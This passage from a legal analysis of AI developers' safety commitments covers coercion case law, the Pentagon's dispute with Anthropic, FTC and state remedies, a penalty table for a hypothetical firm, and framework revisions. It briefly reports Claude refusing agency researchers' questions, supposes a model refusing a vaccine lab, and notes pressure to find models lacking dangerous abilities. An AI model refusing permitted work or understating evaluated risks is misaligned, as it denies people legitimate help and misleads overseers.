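The clearest recent example of alleged coercion is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, said New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten legal action to suppress its speech. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company,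 any mention of consequences, and whether the company took the words as a threat.

It can be hard to prove that government pressure caused a company's decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users said federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts with officials. Someone who blames the White House for an AI developer's safety policy would have similar trouble, since most leading developers had frameworks well before the accord of September 2026.

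The accord looks more like persuasion than coercion. Microsoft did not sign and is not publicly known to have been punished. Even if officials had threatened the signatories, a promise to test models doesn't obviously suppress anyone's speech. A company forced to make that promise might do better to argue that the officials had no legal power to demand it.

### The federal demand for incident reports

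That argument could soon matter. On 4 October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy and make recommendations within 120 days. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting after Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website.

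The task force also told Axios that companies already have a national security duty to report incidents and fix them, and that this is not voluntary. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the report of this statement does not specify how the government will monitor compliance or what sanctions it might impose.

No publicly known statute or regulation is behind the demand. A president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's takeover of steel mills during the Korean War because neither had given him that authority.

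Congress has passed one law that might help, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect some information from industry for national defense. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to require reports from developers of very powerful models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new order or regulation could try the same approach. The government can also require reports in its contracts with developers.

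Without such a basis, a developer that ignored the task force would probably not break federal law, although it would still have to meet any reporting duties under state law. A company that does report commits a crime if it knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency, even in a voluntary report.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's usage restrictions

Refusing a government demand can harm a company even when it has a right to refuse. In 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans were part of its usage policy for customers, not its Responsible Scaling Policy.

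According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to comply on 24 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", but the terms applied to the military only because it had agreed to a contract.

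Hegseth made formal designations under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Both courts reviewed the government's response to the restrictions, not whether Anthropic had followed its safety framework or owed public duties of its own.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) points out that the department had raised Anthropic's risk level in a memo because of the company's dealings with the press. Lin also held that the designation was arbitrary and went beyond the statute before her, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

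On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the government's designation of Anthropic under a 2018 procurement law. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks to be manipulation, even without a bad motive. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on AI policy.

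The two rulings are partly compatible because they involve different statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's view that the statute in her case required a bad motive. But the courts understood the technology differently. Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce the usage policy on the department's systems. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

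The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had considered what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and given it little weight. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products. Seventeen former national security officials later supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the department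 dislikes can lead to a designation. Their argument overstates the ruling, because the department must still show a reasonable national security concern. But judges who defer to the government on security will rarely reject the concern it presents.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree. No decision on the request is publicly known.

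### Public duties and Example Labs

Example Labs makes rules only for itself, so a court in any of these systems is unlikely to require it to consult the public before using clause 4 to amend its framework.

Suppose the company and three rivals set up a body that defines threshold T for the whole industry and decides which models are safe to sell. A new developer whose model the body rejected could ask a British court to review the decision if the government had chosen to rely on the body instead of regulating. In the EU, the developer would have a good argument under *Fra.bo* if customers could not realistically buy an unapproved model. In the United States, the developer would probably do better with an antitrust claim than a constitutional one, unless officials helped to run the body.

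Clause 1 could cause a different problem if Example Labs sold Model One to the Defense Department. The clause promises only testing, but the results might lead the company to train the model to refuse detailed questions about dangerous viruses, and the model might then refuse to help a military laboratory working on vaccines. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the department could treat that training as manipulation and exclude the company if it reasonably considered the refusals a national security risk. Example Labs could reduce the risk of exclusion by putting the restriction only in its contract, but then nothing in the model would stop a user who ignored it.

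## Remedies and how companies change their commitments

If Example Labs loses a case, the remedy depends on which law it broke. It might only have to correct a web page, or it might have to pay its subscribers three times what they lost.

### What a court or regulator can order

The mildest remedy is an order to stop making a false claim and perhaps to correct it. For decades the maker of Listerine advertised that the mouthwash helped prevent colds. In 1975 the FTC ordered it to admit in its next $10 million of advertising that the claim was untrue, and an appeals court largely upheld the order. An AI developer might similarly have to tell its subscribers which models it had released without the tests it had promised.

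The FTC often recovers no money in its first deception case against a company. The agency used to go straight to federal court and win refunds for customers under a provision on injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which concerned a payday lender facing a $1.27 billion award, the Supreme Court unanimously held that this provision does not allow refunds. The FTC can still seek refunds, but in a deception case it generally has to win before its own administrative judge first. It must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Some companies still pay to settle, including DoNotPay, which paid $193,000.

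An FTC order can matter more than money, because it usually lasts 20 years and each violation can cost the company just over $53,000. Google paid no fine in the Buzz settlement of 2011, but a year later it paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had violated the resulting order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 order. Example Labs could not use clause 4, which lets it amend its framework at any time, to change an FTC order.

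State penalties vary widely. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's Unfair Competition Law allows public enforcers only $2,500 per violation, but the total can be large when there are many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for roughly 240,000 misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 each.

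European regulators can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of the AI Act and up to 10% for breaches of competition law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Britain's CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking consumer law.

In an American antitrust case, customers can recover treble damages. The Justice Department can also prosecute the clearest violations as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison for its executives. Judicial review of a private rule-maker usually leads to a milder remedy, in which the court cancels the decision and the organisation has to decide again.

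Several 2026 lawsuits ask for court orders against AI development itself. Judges normally fit an injunction to the violation, so a developer that skipped a promised test might have to run it before selling the model but would not have to stop all training. A public nuisance claim allows a broader order because the usual remedy is to remove the danger, but the plaintiff must first prove that the danger exists.

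### The sums for Example Labs

| Case against Example Labs | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: an untested Model One and a false report about it | 2 violations × $1 million | Up to $2 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of $3 billion | Up to $90 million |
| Antitrust class action | 5 million subscribers × $240 × 5% overcharge × 3 | $180 million |
| EU competition law | 10% of $3 billion | Up to $300 million |
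| California consumer law | 600,000 Californian subscribers × $2,500 | Up to $1.5 billion |

The penalty under SB 53 depends on how a court counts violations, which the Act does not explain. Even $2 million is only about six hours of Example Labs' revenue.

The EU's maximum penalty rises with a company's worldwide turnover, while California's is fixed. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the AI Act's maximum is instead €15 million. Example Labs could be fined under the Act only if it breached the Act itself, not just its own framework.

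The antitrust figure starts from a loss of $60 million, or 5% of the $1.2 billion that subscribers pay in a year. It applies only if a court lets all five million subscribers sue as a class, the agreement affected them for the whole year, and an economist can prove the 5% overcharge. Each percentage point of overcharge adds $36 million after trebling. If the effect lasted only three months, the trebled total would fall to $45 million.

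Example Labs could also have to compensate its rivals' customers. Under American antitrust law, each member of a conspiracy is liable for all the damage and cannot make the others contribute. If three rivals had another 15 million subscribers paying the same price, the trebled total would be $720 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from Example Labs, less anything the others had paid to settle.

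The $1.5 billion is the least realistic figure. It comes from counting each Californian subscriber as a separate violation and applying the maximum penalty to each, whereas a judge would consider how serious the conduct was and what the company could afford. Still, Example Labs faces a greater risk from a false claim on its sign-up page, or from a deal with its rivals, than from the statute written for safety frameworks.

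### Whether enforcement weakens promises

If the law penalises companies for breaking their own promises, they have a reason to promise less. Investigations may also discourage openness. A developer that publishes its missed deadlines gives enforcers evidence, and one that keeps careful records of incidents has more to hand over if subpoenaed.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite seems to fit this argument, because it came about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to "pause training until" stronger security was in place if a model in training became as capable as one that already needed that security. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards.

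Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that promise. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Its new safety roadmap contains goals that are explicitly "not hard commitments".

The best evidence that legal exposure mattered is another footnote, which says that Anthropic addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces criticisms from Nathan Calvin of Encode, who calls the separate compliance framework weaker than the main policy and says it has no binding provisions on the internal use of models. If he is right, Anthropic has kept its more ambitious language out of the document that California is most likely to enforce.

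Another reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone.

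A company worried about lawsuits might not say so, which makes its silence weak evidence that lawsuits didn't influence the change. The timing is stronger evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he started months before California passed SB 53.

The new text also contains promises that are easy to check. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and either follow the safeguards it describes there or report noteworthy departures from them. A company trying mainly to avoid liability probably wouldn't make these promises, because each report adds factual claims that someone could prove false.

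Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. A legal penalty would add to that pressure, so regulators should be wary of relying on a threshold when only the developer can determine whether a model has crossed it.

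OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. The new version dropped persuasion, one of the four main risk categories in the 2023 version, and left that risk to the company's other policies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI had also stopped promising to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had left this out of its list of changes. He thought dropping a commitment was better than ignoring it, but wanted the company to be clearer about the change.

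Both companies were more openly concerned about competitors than about enforcement when they revised their commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Neither revision shows that fear of enforcement caused the change, but enforcement may push future revisions in the same direction, especially after the first penalty.

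### The case for enforcing them anyway

A promise that nobody enforces can mislead people for years. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it had bound itself to pause, even though it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Under the FTC's net-impression test, the footnote about rivals might not have corrected that impression. The agency would still have to show that the pause promise mattered to customers.

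Other people may have relied on Anthropic's promise to pause more than customers did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi considers whether Anthropic benefited from how people reacted to its earlier commitments. For instance, an engineer who chose Anthropic over a rival because of the promise gave the company something valuable in return.

Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. But they worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments without adding anything like Anthropic's risk reports. They also think the old promise made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to release a dangerous model. Karnofsky doubts that any leading developer would slow down much on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, dropping the promise reduced safety only slightly and made the policy more accurate.

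Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model in November, nine months after dropping the pledge. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company also moved dozens of employees from building models to security and monitoring, and said it might extend the delay. A company can therefore pause voluntarily, but without a pledge, nobody outside the company can insist that it do so.

Legislatures can reduce companies' incentive to stay silent by setting minimum requirements. Under SB 53, a large developer cannot escape liability by publishing nothing, although it can still choose undemanding thresholds. The EU's AI Act leaves less room for such thresholds because its safety duties do not depend on what a developer has promised.

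But statutory minimums depend partly on voluntary experiments. Karnofsky observes that lawmakers find it much easier to require something developers already do. If enforcement made companies afraid to try new safeguards publicly, lawmakers would have fewer tested ideas to adopt. A sensible compromise would be to penalise false statements and missed minimums firmly, but be lenient with a company that reports its own failure to meet a more ambitious goal.

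### What federal prosecutors will consider

On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how federal prosecutors will evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The guidance rewards some kinds of openness. A co-chair of the department's AI task force recommended that companies limit what AI agents may do, monitor the agents' effects in real time and welcome independent testing.

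*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a nine-page Justice Department memo that creates no new legal obligations. Under the memo, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, and prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness. They may give a company credit for a programme that devotes enough attention to AI risks, even if it fails to prevent misconduct. Finding a problem early enough to fix and report it counts strongly in the company's favour, but merely instructing a system to "follow the law" is not enough.

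Much of this builds on the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which told prosecutors to ask whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. National Law Review's *Building an AI Governance Program That Satisfies Both DOJ and SEC Compliance* notes that they also ask whether a company's controls prevent misuse of AI that would break its code of conduct. A framework that a company published but never put into practice would do badly on these questions.

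The credit applies only in federal criminal cases, so a company that reports an incident to prosecutors may still be giving the FTC, a state attorney general or its own investors evidence to use against it.

Smalley also reports that the memo cites the White House accord of September. Prosecutors may therefore compare a company's controls with those in the accord, although the accord is not law. The accord originally had no deadlines, but its signatories have now set some. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes a White House statement that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The December deadline is definite, but a company that misses the January date can say it only promised to aim for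 it.

### Rules for drafters

A company can lower its legal risk without making its framework meaningless. Five rules cover most of the problems:

1. **State facts that the company can prove.** "We ran these four tests on this model in May" is safer than "we test rigorously", provided that it is true. Words such as "every" need someone to check the exceptions.
2. **Give each promise an owner and a record.** Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows what a record can look like. For a goal on finding ways past its own safeguards, it gives the original wording, the target date of 1 January 2027 and the completion date of 6 October 2026.
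3. **Announce changes before acting on them.** Anthropic's 2025 policy required publication before a change took effect, while the 2026 version also allows publication on the same day. Earlier notice leaves less time in which customers could be reading a promise that no longer applies.
4. **Decide independently of rivals.** The company should base a pause on its own evidence of danger and write down its reasons at the time.
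5. **Ask the competition agencies before any joint step.** Their advice will not stop private lawsuits, but it can reveal an objection before the companies sign anything.

Example Labs could rewrite its four clauses like this:

| Clause | New wording | Owner and record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Before releasing a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, we run the biological tests in Annex A. Our release report lists any we omit." | Head of biosecurity; dated test log |
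| 2 | "We publish our safety test results within 30 days of each release." | Head of evaluations; publication log |
| 3 | "We will pause training at threshold T until the safeguards in Annex B are in place." | Chief safety officer; minutes of the decision |
| 4 | "We may amend this framework. We will publish each change and our reasons 14 days before it takes effect." | General counsel; archive of all versions |

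The new clause 3 avoids the competition problem because it no longer depends on what rivals do. It is also the hardest to keep, since Example Labs would have to stop even if everyone else continued. If the company isn't willing to do that, it should leave the clause out and promise only to publish its risk assessment when a model reaches T.
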